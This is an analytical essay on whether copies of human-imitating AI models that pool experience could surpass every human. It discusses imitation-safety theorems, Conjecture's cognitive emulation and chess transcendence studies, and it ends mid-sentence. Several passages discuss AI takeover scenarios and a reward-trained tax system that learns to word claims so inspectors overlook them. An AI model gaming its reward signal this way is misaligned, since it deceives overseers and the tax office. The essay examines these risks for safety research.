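# Pooling experience across AI copies, and whether it carries human-level imitators past any human

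## How copies of a model can pool experience, and why people cannot

Pooling means making what one copy of an AI model has learned available to the other copies. People have no close equivalent. Over a forty-year career, a tax adviser learns from her own clients. She can write a textbook or train a junior, but she cannot merge her experience with another adviser's. The owner of an AI model can run a thousand copies at once, each with different clients, and has several technical ways to give every copy what was learned from all of them.

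This matters most for systems that begin by imitating people. If such a system is about as good as a skilled human, pooling might make it better than every human who does the same work. How far and how fast it would improve, and whether a rule against pooling would keep it at human level, are open questions.

### Weights, copies and imitators

These systems are neural networks, programs that pass an input, such as a sentence or an image, through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. In an October 2025 conversation with the comedian Jon Stewart, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, described a weight as a number of votes. Ludditus' *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton* reprints the captions of that conversation. Each unit receives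 votes from other units for or against switching on, and learning changes how many votes each connection carries. Programmers write only the rule for adjusting the weights, and the rest comes from the data, as Hinton also explains in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm in December 2024.

After training, a model's weights are a large file. Anyone who has the file can load it onto one machine or a thousand, and each running instance is a copy. All the copies start out the same. Engineers can also keep adjusting the weights with new data after the main training, which is called fine-tuning. If they fine-tune two copies on different data, the copies end up with different weights.

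An imitator is a model trained only to predict and reproduce what people do. For example, training on a million letters from tax advisers to their clients adjusts the model's weights until it can take the opening of a letter and continue it much as an adviser would. A human-level imitator does the work about as well as a skilled person.

The frontier models of 2026 do not fit this description. Their developers train them at length by imitation, but then also by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and shifts the weights towards whatever earned the reward, whether or not any human ever did it that way. The pure human-level imitator is a proposed design that appeals to people who want a system that stays within human limits. Hinton's comparison of today's language models to early Go programs, which mimicked expert moves and could never surpass the experts, can obscure this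 difference. He made it in a public lecture in Hobart in January 2026, which Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises, though he also thought the next stage was already beginning, as it has for models that learn from rewards.

### Why networks can average and brains cannot

Hinton points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that engineers build digital computers so that the same program gives the same result on any machine. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it means that a given weight does the same job in every copy of a model. Suppose training on one copy's data would raise a weight by 0.002, and training on another copy's data would lower it by 0.001. The mean, a rise of 0.0005, is a sensible compromise for both copies because the two changes apply to the same connection in the same network.

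People cannot pool experience this way because each brain learns with its own neurons, and its connection strengths suit the quirks of those neurons. No connection in one person's brain corresponds to a particular connection in another's, so even a perfect list of everyone's connection strengths would give nothing worth averaging. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, since the knowledge dies with the hardware. The only way to pass the knowledge on is for a younger learner to mimic an older one's outputs, which he describes as slow and painful. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports an example he gave at a conference in May 2023, that someone who has learned a great deal of quantum mechanics still faces a long struggle to teach it to anyone else.

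The averaging itself is simple. Write *w* for the weights that all *N* copies share, and Δ₁, Δ₂, … Δ_N for the changes that each copy's own data call for. Every copy then moves to

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / *N*.

If each copy of a model takes one small training step on an equal share of the data, averaging the copies' weights gives exactly the same result as a single model taking one step on all the data, because the slope of the average error is the average of the slopes. This holds for plain gradient descent, the basic method of nudging each weight in the direction that reduces error. If the copies train separately for longer before anyone averages their weights, the results differ, because each copy computes its later changes from weights the others never had. Whether averaging long-separated copies still produces a good model has to be tested by experiment.

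Because the formula divides the sum by *N*, a lesson that only one copy in a thousand has met enters the average at a thousandth of its original size, while lessons that many copies meet keep nearly their full strength. A rare lesson may therefore need repetition, or deliberate extra weight, before the other copies act on it. This qualifies one of Hinton's best-known lines, which Brown reports from the 2023 conference, that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

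### What the bandwidth figures count

Hinton often puts numbers on this contrast. On the *Big Technology Podcast*, as transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes. People share what they learn through language, at roughly 100 bits a sentence. In the Hobart lecture, according to Stellar Moments, he compared that with a billion bits for two digital agents, a factor of ten million. The abstract of his June 2025 lecture in Bristol, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, gives the figure as "millions of times more efficient". In a talk at Queen's University in January 2026, he raised it to billions, according to Stellar Moments' summary *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

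These figures disagree less than they seem to. The ratio, which nobody measured, depends on the assumed size of the network. A billion divided by 100 is ten million, and a trillion divided by 100 is ten billion.

The ratio also compares bits transmitted, not knowledge gained. Two copies that had studied the same cases would still exchange a trillion bits when they averaged, but they would learn almost nothing new. A message as short as "the filing deadline is now 31 July", however, can help an adviser correct every return she files that summer, because she already knows what a deadline is and what happens to people who miss one. The bandwidth comparison therefore gives a ceiling on how much could pass between copies in one exchange. It doesn't measure how much better each copy then does its job, so it can't be used to forecast when pooled copies would overtake the best human.

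Models can also share knowledge through distillation, which conveys more than ordinary speech but less than a full exchange of weights. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes training a single model to reproduce the combined outputs of a group. Averaging the predictions of many models improves almost any machine learning system, but running them all takes a lot of computation. The student learns from its teachers' answers without access to their weights, much as brains learn by mimicry, but it gets far more information than a human student does. In the Queen's lecture, as Stellar Moments reports it, Hinton said that a language model acting as teacher supplies about 32,000 probabilities at each step, one for every word or word fragment that could come next, while a human teacher supplies one word. Even the tiny probabilities are informative,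 because they can teach the student, for example, that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

### A thousand copies of a tax adviser

The owner of an AI tax adviser that is a human-level imitator might run 1,000 copies of it for a month. One copy gets mostly divorcing clients, another gets farmers, and another gets people who live in Austria and work in Slovenia. Each case produces a trajectory, which is a record of the client's questions and papers, the steps the copy took, the advice it gave, and what the tax office did with the return.

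Hinton has weight averaging in mind. Engineers fine-tune each copy on its own month of cases, collect the thousand sets of weight changes, average them, and apply the average to every copy. The client files can stay on the machines that handled them, because only the weight changes are sent. The copies must share an architecture and, in practice, start from the same weights, or their weights will not correspond.

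Alternatively, the engineers can gather the trajectories themselves into one training set, fine-tune a single model on it, and replace all 1,000 copies with that model. This method doesn't require matching up the internals of different models, so the records could also come from a rival company's model or from human advisers. A copy that went wrong in training doesn't harm the others as long as someone keeps its bad cases out of the training set.

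With shared memory, copies pool experience through a notebook they can all search, without changing their weights. A copy that loses an argument with the tax office over a farmhouse writes a note about it, and any copy that later meets a farmhouse searches the notebook before it answers. This takes effect within minutes, and it is the closest of these methods to how a human office uses its files. The lesson reaches a copy only if the search finds the right note and the copy can apply what it reads.

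Pooling spreads experience among copies but does not improve its quality. An imitator that trains on its own letters, with no indication of which advice worked, mostly learns to keep writing the same kind of letters, mistakes included. To improve its judgement, it needs a selection signal, which is information that marks the better attempts, such as the tax office accepting a return or a senior human adviser correcting a draft. Copies can share plain facts without one. For example, a copy that finds a new statute in a client's papers can pass it on whether or not its advice was sound. But whether pooling improves judgement depends heavily on where the signal comes from.

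### Pooling the demonstrators, and pooling the copies

Pooling can happen at two stages, which people often confuse. Before deployment, developers train one model on the behaviour of a great many humans, so the model pools its demonstrators' experience. After deployment, copies of the model might also pool what each has learned on the job.

Hinton's favourite evidence for pooling comes from training, before the copies are deployed. He says chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person because their copies average their weight changes. But those copies were working through training data, most of it written by people, to produce a single model. Splitting the reading among thousands of copies saves time, but one machine that took the same steps in the same order, over a far longer period, would have arrived at essentially the same weights. Stellar Moments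 reports that in the Queen's lecture, Hinton credited sharing between copies for GPT-5's ability to answer questions about tax filing dates in Slovenia. The simpler explanation is that somebody had written the dates down and the model's training covered the page. The breadth of these chatbots shows how much human authors know between them, but it is weak evidence about what a thousand deployed copies could teach each other.

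An AI tax adviser draws on the letters of thousands of human advisers before any copy has met a client, and it may already have more knowledge than any one of them. A ban on exchange between copies would not remove that knowledge. Pooling among the copies could add what those advisers never recorded, such as a rule that parliament passed last week, a new practice at the tax office, or the outcome of an argument that nobody had tried before.

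### The individual bound

A system satisfies the individual bound if, for everything it can do, some single human could do it too. Such a system can still be much more capable than the average person. For example, a copy that matched the best tax adviser alive would satisfy the bound and be worth a great deal of money.

Copies can also combine what different individuals know. In the Queen's lecture, as Stellar Moments tells it, Hinton imagines a thousand students at a university with a thousand courses. Each takes one course, they keep sharing weights, and after a few years every student knows the content of all thousand. Each then knows far more than any real student, but only things that were taught in one of the courses. An AI tax adviser that pooled knowledge this way would look human on each simple question, since some specialist could have given the same answer. It would outperform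 every human adviser when a client is a farmer, is getting a divorce and works across the border, if no living adviser has mastered all three fields.

Pooling could also lead beyond the union, to ability that no human has. Another of Hinton's illustrations, in Brown's report, suggests how: a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor with a thousand could not. If a drug harms one patient in 100,000, about 99 in 100 doctors with a thousand patients each will never see a case, and the one who does will probably put it down to bad luck. The doctor with 100 million patients would have about a thousand cases to compare. No single practitioner had this knowledge to contribute, because it appears only when someone compares the records. Finding it requires the ability to compare that many records, but no more intelligence than an ordinary doctor has.

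Human institutions also pool experience. Health services keep registries of side effects, courts publish their rulings, and a firm with a thousand human advisers solves the case of the divorcing farmer by passing the file from one adviser to another. In that sense any competent organisation exceeds the individual bound, so a system that exceeds it has not necessarily gone beyond what people achieve together. But people pool experience slowly, and they can share only what they can put into words or figures. A registry can take years to show that a drug is dangerous, and each doctor then has to read the warning and remember it when treating a patient it applies to.

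## Arguments over whether imitation sets a human ceiling

Several arguments and one theorem support the expectation that a model that learned everything it does by copying people will do only what people do. They all concern a single imitator, however, and don't carry over easily to a thousand imitators that share what they learn.

### What a good imitation rules out

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, ask whether an advanced imitator might cause human extinction. They note that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes imitators to be accurate.

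Most of the paper rebuts other people's arguments about how imitation could fail, and two of the rebuttals bear on skill as well as safety. David Krueger suggested that "do this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do this as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and start acting optimally. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all of its data, and that a rule that is human in most situations and optimal in a few is more complicated than one that is human throughout. They add that even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to tell apart from optimal planning.

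Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that takes its own output to be the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe a character who takes over the world but can't write a plan that would work, so an imitator of that author can't either.

This last reply, that the imitator cannot write what no human could write, comes close to the individual bound. But Cohen and Hutter need it only for the extreme case of taking over the world. Their conclusion would still hold if an imitator were somewhat better than the best living tax adviser. They do not discuss copies that exchange what they have learned.

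The opening observation, that no human has taken control of humanity, is also weak evidence, because no human has had a realistic chance to. We can learn little from history about what people would do with such a chance, and some might well take it. A defender can answer that there would be many imitators and that none would acquire such power overnight. That may be right about world domination, but the same problem applies more generally, since we have evidence of how people behave only in positions they have been in, and pooling puts an imitator in a position nobody has occupied.

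### Bounding a system by design

Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed building a human ceiling into AI systems. Its plan, called cognitive emulation, is to assemble systems from parts that people understand, so that the systems reason roughly as humans do. They should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." The steps of their reasoning must match a human's, with nothing unexplained in between, but this doesn't require simulating a brain.

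Conjecture wants to know in advance what a system can do. Developers of ordinary large models often discover abilities after release, so they can't say when a model will become dangerous. Conjecture hopes that a system made of understood parts would stay in the range where human laws and institutions already work. It accepts that this approach would build capable AI more slowly, and that a careless or malicious user could still do great harm.

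Conjecture's test of success is that emulations should be able to replace the humans in any organisation without drastically changing how it behaves. A firm could replace its 1,000 tax advisers with emulations one at a time and change little. But if at the end of each day the emulations merged everything they had learned, which human staff can't do, the firm would behave quite differently and the swap would fail the test. Conjecture's proposal describes the limits of one system and doesn't cover copies or pooling.

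A reader commenting on the proposal wrote that we don't seem to know how to build safe corporations out of ordinary humans, so it is odd to claim long experience of building safe systems at human level. If the commenter is right, limiting each part to human level does not limit the whole system, even before the parts start sharing memories.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) replaced the intuition with a theorem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. "Online" means that the imitator keeps learning while it works and can still call on the human it imitates, the demonstrator. Earlier theory assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as a driving simulator does after a crash. The paper drops that assumption because some real situations can't be restarted, such as a sales representative's relationship with a client they have offended.

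The imitator starts with a long list of candidate models of the human demonstrator. Each model gives a probability for every action in every situation, and the imitator assigns each model a credence. When the human acts, the imitator multiplies each model's credence by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, but the imitator chooses its own actions in an unusual way.

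1. It makes a shortlist of credible candidates. A candidate gets in if its credence is at least α times the combined credence of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any candidate on the shortlist gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. When the candidates disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability it asks the human to act instead.

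Suppose an AI tax adviser must either claim a relief or leave it out, and has two candidates on its shortlist. One candidate gives claiming the relief a probability of 0.9 and leaving it out 0.1, while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The AI uses the lower probability for each action, so it claims the relief with probability 0.6, leaves it out with probability 0.1, and asks the human with the remaining probability of 0.3.

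As long as the true model of the human is on the shortlist, the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives an action can't exceed the human's own probability of taking it. When the imitator acts alone, it is therefore never more likely than the human to take any given action, so it never does anything the human would never do. Asking for help slightly raises the total probability of an action. If the first candidate is the true one, the relief is left out with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with 0.1 for the human alone. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, the chance of an action rises by a factor of at most 1 + θ.

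Cohen and colleagues then prove that the arrangement keeps working. Write *c* for the credence that the true model had at the start. It stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/*c*, which is 99.9 per cent if α is a thousandth of *c*. Requests for help also have to become rare. If there are *A* possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most

*s* = *A* (24/*c* + 12) / α³.

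Their final theorem covers bad events. For any event that would have probability *p* over *t* steps with the human in charge, it puts an upper limit on the probability that the event occurs under the imitator while the true model stays on the shortlist. This limit shrinks to zero as *p* does.

In a small simulation of the method, an employee of a luxury travel agency picks restaurants for three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the place needs a Michelin star. Each client has private preferences and quits once it's clear that the choices don't match them. The imitator starts with about half a million candidate models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations.

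The proven guarantee is much weaker than this performance. The factors of 1 + θ multiply over a long run, and the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all make the same disaster more likely. For very small *p*, the limit behaves roughly like *t*²*s* divided by the cube of log(1/*p*), so it falls extremely slowly as *p* shrinks. With the travel agency's settings and equal starting credence for every candidate, the limit is useful only if *p* is so small that writing it as a decimal would take more than ten quadrillion zeros. The theorem gives a strong guarantee about things the human would never do, but for things the human would do very rarely, it mostly shows that some limit exists.

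The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many real contexts. The designers must guess *c* to choose α. And the world must respond to an action the same way whether the human or the imitator took it.

### A thousand copies under the same theorem

The theorem covers one imitator and one demonstrator, so applying it to many copies takes further reasoning. In the simple case, 1,000 copies never communicate. If each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing some disaster in a year, the chance that at least one does is at most one in a thousand. The same would be true of 1,000 human advisers. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. This lowers the chance that at least one fails, but when one does, many others probably fail too.

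One way to apply the theorem to copies that pool their experience is to treat them as a single imitator that works through all of their cases in one long sequence. The cap *s* on requests for help doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 1,000 pooled copies would share one cap instead of having one each. The firm would then need much less of its human expert's time.

Pooling makes the proof's guarantee weaker than it is for separate copies. A sequence with 1,000 times as many steps makes *t*² a million times larger, and the limit on bad events grows by nearly the same factor. The pooled system is not necessarily a million times more dangerous, because the limit was very loose to begin with. The copies would also share a single shortlist, so if the true model ever dropped off it, every copy would lose its protection at once.

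A deeper problem is that the theorem compares the imitator's behaviour with what the demonstrator would have done given the same history. For the pooled system, that history contains the client files of 1,000 advisers. No demonstrator has ever worked from such a history, so it matters a great deal who answers when the imitator asks for help.

Suppose the human expert looks only at the current client's file. The imitator then gradually learns to ignore the other 999 files, as she does. It stays within human limits, but the firm gains nothing from pooling case histories. If the expert instead tried to take all of the files into account, she couldn't read them all, so she would have to rely on summaries, search results or advice from other software. The theorem would then guarantee that the imitator is similar to a human with those aids, who may be far more capable than any unaided adviser.

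Under the theorem, only the human's actions count as evidence about how to behave. The imitator can look at its own past actions as part of the history, but they don't change its credences. The theorem therefore wouldn't cover a company that trained its copies on each other's successful returns.

### Predicting people who don't exist yet

The pooled imitator has to predict what an adviser with a thousand careers of experience would do. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) consider this kind of prediction in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where they treat a language model as a general predictor and ask what happens when someone has it predict humans nobody has yet seen.

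An imitator of tax advisers could learn how letters by advisers with 20 years' experience differ from letters by advisers with five. If a prompt implied that the writer had 200 years of experience, the imitator might extend the trend and write a better letter than any in its training data. This would still be prediction, because the letter would be its best guess at what such a person would write. The target of imitation can therefore, at least in principle, be above the level of everyone in the training data.

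It is hard to say how well a model would imitate a 200-year-old adviser, because training corrects its predictions only about advisers who exist. The model might extrapolate well, or it might write like a 20-year veteran who claims more experience. It might even infer that a letter from such an adviser was probably written by an AI, and imitate that AI. Even with a prompt for superhuman advice, the model still needs the knowledge and reasoning to produce it. Pooled records could supply some of the knowledge.

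*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025, section 2.5.3) argues more directly against a human ceiling, on the grounds that an imitator can have broader training data than any person, use tools, and communicate with other instances of itself at high bandwidth.

Breadth is the easiest of these to accept, as the case of the divorcing farmer suggests. Even within a single specialism, an imitator may outperform every adviser it learned from, an effect called transcendence. The argument from tools is less clear, because people use tools too. If an AI adviser outperforms human advisers by running a tax calculator, a human with the same calculator might do equally well. But a human can't try 10,000 versions of a return in a morning. Whether that breaks the individual bound depends on how much time the hypothetical human gets, which the bound as usually stated leaves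 open.

Communication between instances is the only item on the list that involves pooling. A frozen model's breadth stays the same after training ends, but the experience available through communication grows with every case that any copy handles, and it grows faster the more copies there are. This doesn't make communication the bigger advantage today, but it does mean that a release-day test correctly showing one copy to be no better than a human could be out of date a year later, even if the weights hadn't changed.

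### Whether a frozen model can keep learning

A different argument for a ceiling starts from the limits of imitation itself. Suppose engineers train a network to imitate a game-playing program as that program learns an Atari game from scratch. The program improves steadily by changing its own weights over a million steps. The engineers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it continue playing. Would it keep improving, as the original program would, and discover strategies that were not in its training data?

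Sceptics expect that an imitator of a learning program wouldn't keep improving as the original did. The original program improved because an update rule kept changing its weights. The imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those updates with its own weights fixed, using only the temporary calculations it makes when choosing each move. An idealised imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, including the learning program, and would continue the improvement perfectly. A real network can only find the closest match that a fixed network can compute.

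Experiments on this question are easy to misread. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding the way through a maze can then walk it in two minutes. She has learned that maze, but she may not have become better at exploring mazes. A clean test would end the training record while the teacher was still improving, then check whether the frozen student went on to do better than anything in the record.

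A model trained on people's writing might be good at imitating a student who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and the same student after a month of study. It doesn't follow that it can imitate the learning that happens in between. If the sceptics are right, a frozen imitator, which no longer learns, can't match a human expert who spends years building a field that is absent from the training data. Over a long enough period, the imitator's ceiling would then be lower than the best human.

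The sceptics' favourite illustration is a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Developers train a language model on data stripped of linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several good textbooks on the subject into the model's context window, the text it can read while working. Could the model answer hard questions that the books don't answer?

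The sceptics predict failure because of how these models work. A transformer, the standard design for language models, produces each word by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without knowing what a matrix is. The model would have to build up that whole chain in one pass through its layers, then do so again for the next word. A human student also starts out baffled, but after a few weeks her brain has changed and she finds the same page easy.

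One reply is that the model can write notes. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation in its own words, and later passes can start from that explanation. This gets around the limit on depth, because a conclusion from the last layer goes back into the first. Models also store intermediate results for text they have already read, and these could do some of what changed weights do in a brain. Further training by reinforcement could teach a model to write the notes that help it most, and to try another explanation when one doesn't help.

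The sceptics answer that such notes are no different from a textbook. If no book can explain eigenvectors to this model in a single pass, they see no reason why its own notes could. They accept that a frozen model can imitate small amounts of learning, perhaps what a person picks up in a minute. The disagreement is over how much more it can imitate, which may depend on its design. A network with a very large internal state that carries over from one word to the next could in principle imitate a long course of learning, but it is unclear whether anyone could train it to do so.

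I find neither side's argument decisive in theory, and for pooling the answer matters less than it first appears.

Much of the information that AI copies would pool, such as a new filing deadline or a table of a drug's rare side effects, uses concepts the model already has. The copies could exceed every individual human by sharing such information, even if no model with frozen weights ever learned linear algebra from a book.

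According to the sceptical argument, lasting improvement has to come from an added algorithm that collects new data and changes the weights. Engineers run such an algorithm when they fine-tune a model on its copies' cases or average the copies' weight changes. The ceiling on frozen models then no longer applies, which weakens the sceptical argument as a case for safety. It is unknown whether such an algorithm could build a new field of mathematics.

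### Tests on models trained only on old text

The linear algebra experiment remains a thought experiment. The nearest real tests use "vintage" models, trained only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The researchers wanted to know whether such models, which should know nothing of digital computers, could learn to program in Python from examples.

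A series of vintage models attempted a standard set of programming problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions to learn from and 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. The vintage models' correct answers were all either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

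Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It might, but with 100 attempts per problem, a one-character change could also happen by chance. The result so far fits the sceptics' prediction, though the improvement with scale gives their opponents some hope. It can't settle the matter, because the models had examples rather than a textbook and were weak in other ways too.

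Vintage models are weak partly because most are small and partly because old books reach them through error-prone scanning. Talkie is the largest of those compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), and the others have between 340 million and about 7 billion weights. Levine and colleagues described a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, as their next step. In controlled tests, models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from conventional scans as from human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that models trained purely on historical text were the best at judging which answers fit a period, but couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers freely. A vintage model that appears not to have learned a new subject may therefore just be bad at writing answers.

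Leaks of later text into the training data could have the opposite effect. Despite the filtering, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, presumably from misdated documents or later introductions to old books. A few stray pages about computers could make its programming look better than it is. A much better test of what written notes can do for a frozen model would use a larger vintage model with cleaner data, a full textbook, and questions that go beyond the book.

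### What pooling adds to imitation

How far the safety arguments apply depends on what the copies pool. If they share only new human demonstrations, the system still learns by imitation, though it now imitates a group of people rather than one person. If they train on their own unfiltered attempts, they imitate an earlier version of the model. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on constant pressure towards human behaviour. That pressure is missing in the second case, so small departures from human behaviour can build up uncorrected.

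A selection signal changes more, because a company that trains every copy on the returns the tax office accepted is rewarding whatever gets returns accepted. The best method might be careful work, or it might be wording claims in a way that inspectors tend to overlook. Cohen and Hutter distinguish sharply between imitators and systems that developers train to be as competent as possible, and they warn only about long-term planners of the second kind. Training on a month of filtered tax returns doesn't create a long-term planner, but it does move the system away from the kind of training their argument covers.

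*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why penalising the system for straying too far from the original imitator can fail as a way to keep the benefits of selection. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator is unsure what the human would do, so it gives some probability to many strange actions. A system that seeks reward can then choose a strange action that scores well and incurs only a small penalty. The paper's proposed remedy is the cautious imitator that asks for help when unsure, but nobody yet knows how to compute it at a practical scale.

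Pooling routinely puts AI copies in unfamiliar situations, because every decision can draw on experience that no human has had. A developer who wants to rely on the safety of imitation would therefore have to make a new case that the pooled system is safe, including its memory, its training loop and whatever signal is used to select which attempts to keep.

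## Experiments with models that imitate many people at once

Transcendence occurs when an imitator outperforms everyone it learned from. Researchers have tested it mostly with chess games and invented facts, because they can measure how good each demonstrator was in these settings.

### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on games from Lichess, a free chess server that rates players by their results. The average rating is about 1500. The researchers started with roughly a billion games from 2023 and trained three separate models, using only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

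Each model is a transformer with 50 million weights that learned to predict the next character in written records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". It never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three strength levels. A model that failed five times to produce a legal move lost the game.

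The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its own predictions. If a model gives move *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

*p*ᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ).

At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts its demonstrators would. As the temperature falls towards zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

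At a temperature of 0.001, the model capped at 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model capped at 1300 reached about 1500. Both beat their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap and played about as well as the people in its data.

By the standard rating formula, a 450-point advantage means that the model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below should score about 93 per cent against a player rated 1000.

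To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games this model had played against the weakest Stockfish level. They used Stockfish to compare the moves the model made at the lowest temperature with those it would have made at higher temperatures.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
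| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain in winning chances was only about two percentage points, but in some positions it was more than five. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably well until they blunder at an important moment. A model that avoids a few of these blunders can win many more games.

### Why the errors have to differ

In *Transcendence*, a blog post about the study, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare the model to a beginner who plays in front of a huge audience of weak players and always makes the move that most of them shout. Each spectator sometimes misses something, but they rarely miss the same thing at the same time.

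Suppose ten players face the same position. Each finds the best move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake that none of the others make. An imitator trained on all ten gives the best move a probability of 0.6 and each mistake 0.04. At temperature 1 it is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as each player. At temperature 0.5 it is right about 96 per cent of the time, and if it always takes the most likely move, it is always right.

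Suppose instead that the players all make the same mistake 60 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, the imitator is right 40 per cent of the time, as they are. Lowering the temperature, which made the imitator better than every player in the previous case, now makes it worse than all of them. It is right 31 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5, and never right if it always picks the most likely move.

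The best move only has to be more common than any single mistake, even if it falls short of a majority. If the ten players found it 20 per cent of the time and spread their errors evenly over ten other moves, each mistake would have a probability of 0.08, and the imitator could still always be right.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary in a simple version of this setting, where every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 then behaves like a demonstrator picked at random, so its average score equals the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's. They also prove that an imitator can outperform a single demonstrator whose mistakes are random. For example, such an imitator of a tax adviser would consistently give the advice she gives on a good day.

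The explanation for the failure at 1500 is less certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that players rated 1500 and 2000 don't differ in this way. If so, stronger players' remaining errors would be harder to remove by voting.

To check this, the researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, using entropy scaled from 0 (everyone plays the same move) to 1 (choices are spread evenly over all legal moves). Average entropy fell as the cap rose, as they had predicted. But this compares only three datasets, and most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the comparison leaves out much of the middle of the game. Entropy also doesn't distinguish harmless variety among good moves from variety among mistakes.

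The models' design may also have limited them. All three ended up near 1500, and *Tracking vs. Deciding* (Li and Jiang, 2026) mentions an earlier 50-million-weight model trained on game records that also reached about 1500. Zhang and Malach's team got their original training code from that model's creator. If models of this kind stop improving near 1500, one trained under a 1500 cap could not transcend it, however varied the data. Training larger models under the same caps would help separate the two explanations.

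The success at lower caps is more convincing because a model with a different design also plays above the level of the people it imitates. Zhang and Malach report that Maia 1, an older model that works from board positions instead of written game records, plays at around 1500 after training on players rated between 1100 and 1200.

Many people can reach a rating of 1500, so although these models exceeded the people they imitated, they did not exceed what an individual human can achieve. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

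### When the data include strong players

Li and Jiang trained a chess imitator without a rating cap, on Lichess games by players rated from about 600 to 2800. Their final model has 120 million weights and takes only the record of moves as input. In 253 rated games of bullet chess, in which players have very little time, it reached a rating of 2570, which is in the top 1 per cent of Lichess bullet players but below the strongest players in its training data.

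This result shows that training on players from beginners to masters doesn't automatically produce an imitator stronger than the masters. It isn't a clean counterexample to transcendence, though, because Li and Jiang wanted an opponent that plays like a human, mistakes included, and the model's input includes a rating that sets the level it imitates.

Removing the weak players' games from the training data did not improve a smaller model. The model trained only on strong players predicted 53.8 per cent of opening moves correctly, compared with 50.0 per cent for the model trained on everyone, but it was less accurate in the endgame, at 40.4 per cent compared with 46.8. It also had a higher rate of illegal moves, 1.82 per cent compared with 1.06, and lost a 100-game match to the model trained on everyone.

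Li and Jiang's explanation is that a model that can't see the board has to work out where the pieces are from the moves. Weak players reach strange positions, which give the model practice. Variety helps here by covering more situations rather than by cancelling errors. Much of this benefit might disappear for a model that sees the board.

It worked better to keep all the games but give the strongest players' games up to 20 times the weight of the weakest players'. The resulting model beat an unweighted model of the same size by 41 wins to 24. A ratio of about 200 to 1 produced weaker play. The ratings act as a selection signal, so part of the final model's strength comes from information about who plays well.

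### Three routes past the demonstrators

Chess players of similar strength all face much the same task. Most human knowledge is more divided, since farmers know about soil and divorce lawyers know about custody. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extend the idea to specialists and separate three ways in which an imitator can outperform them:

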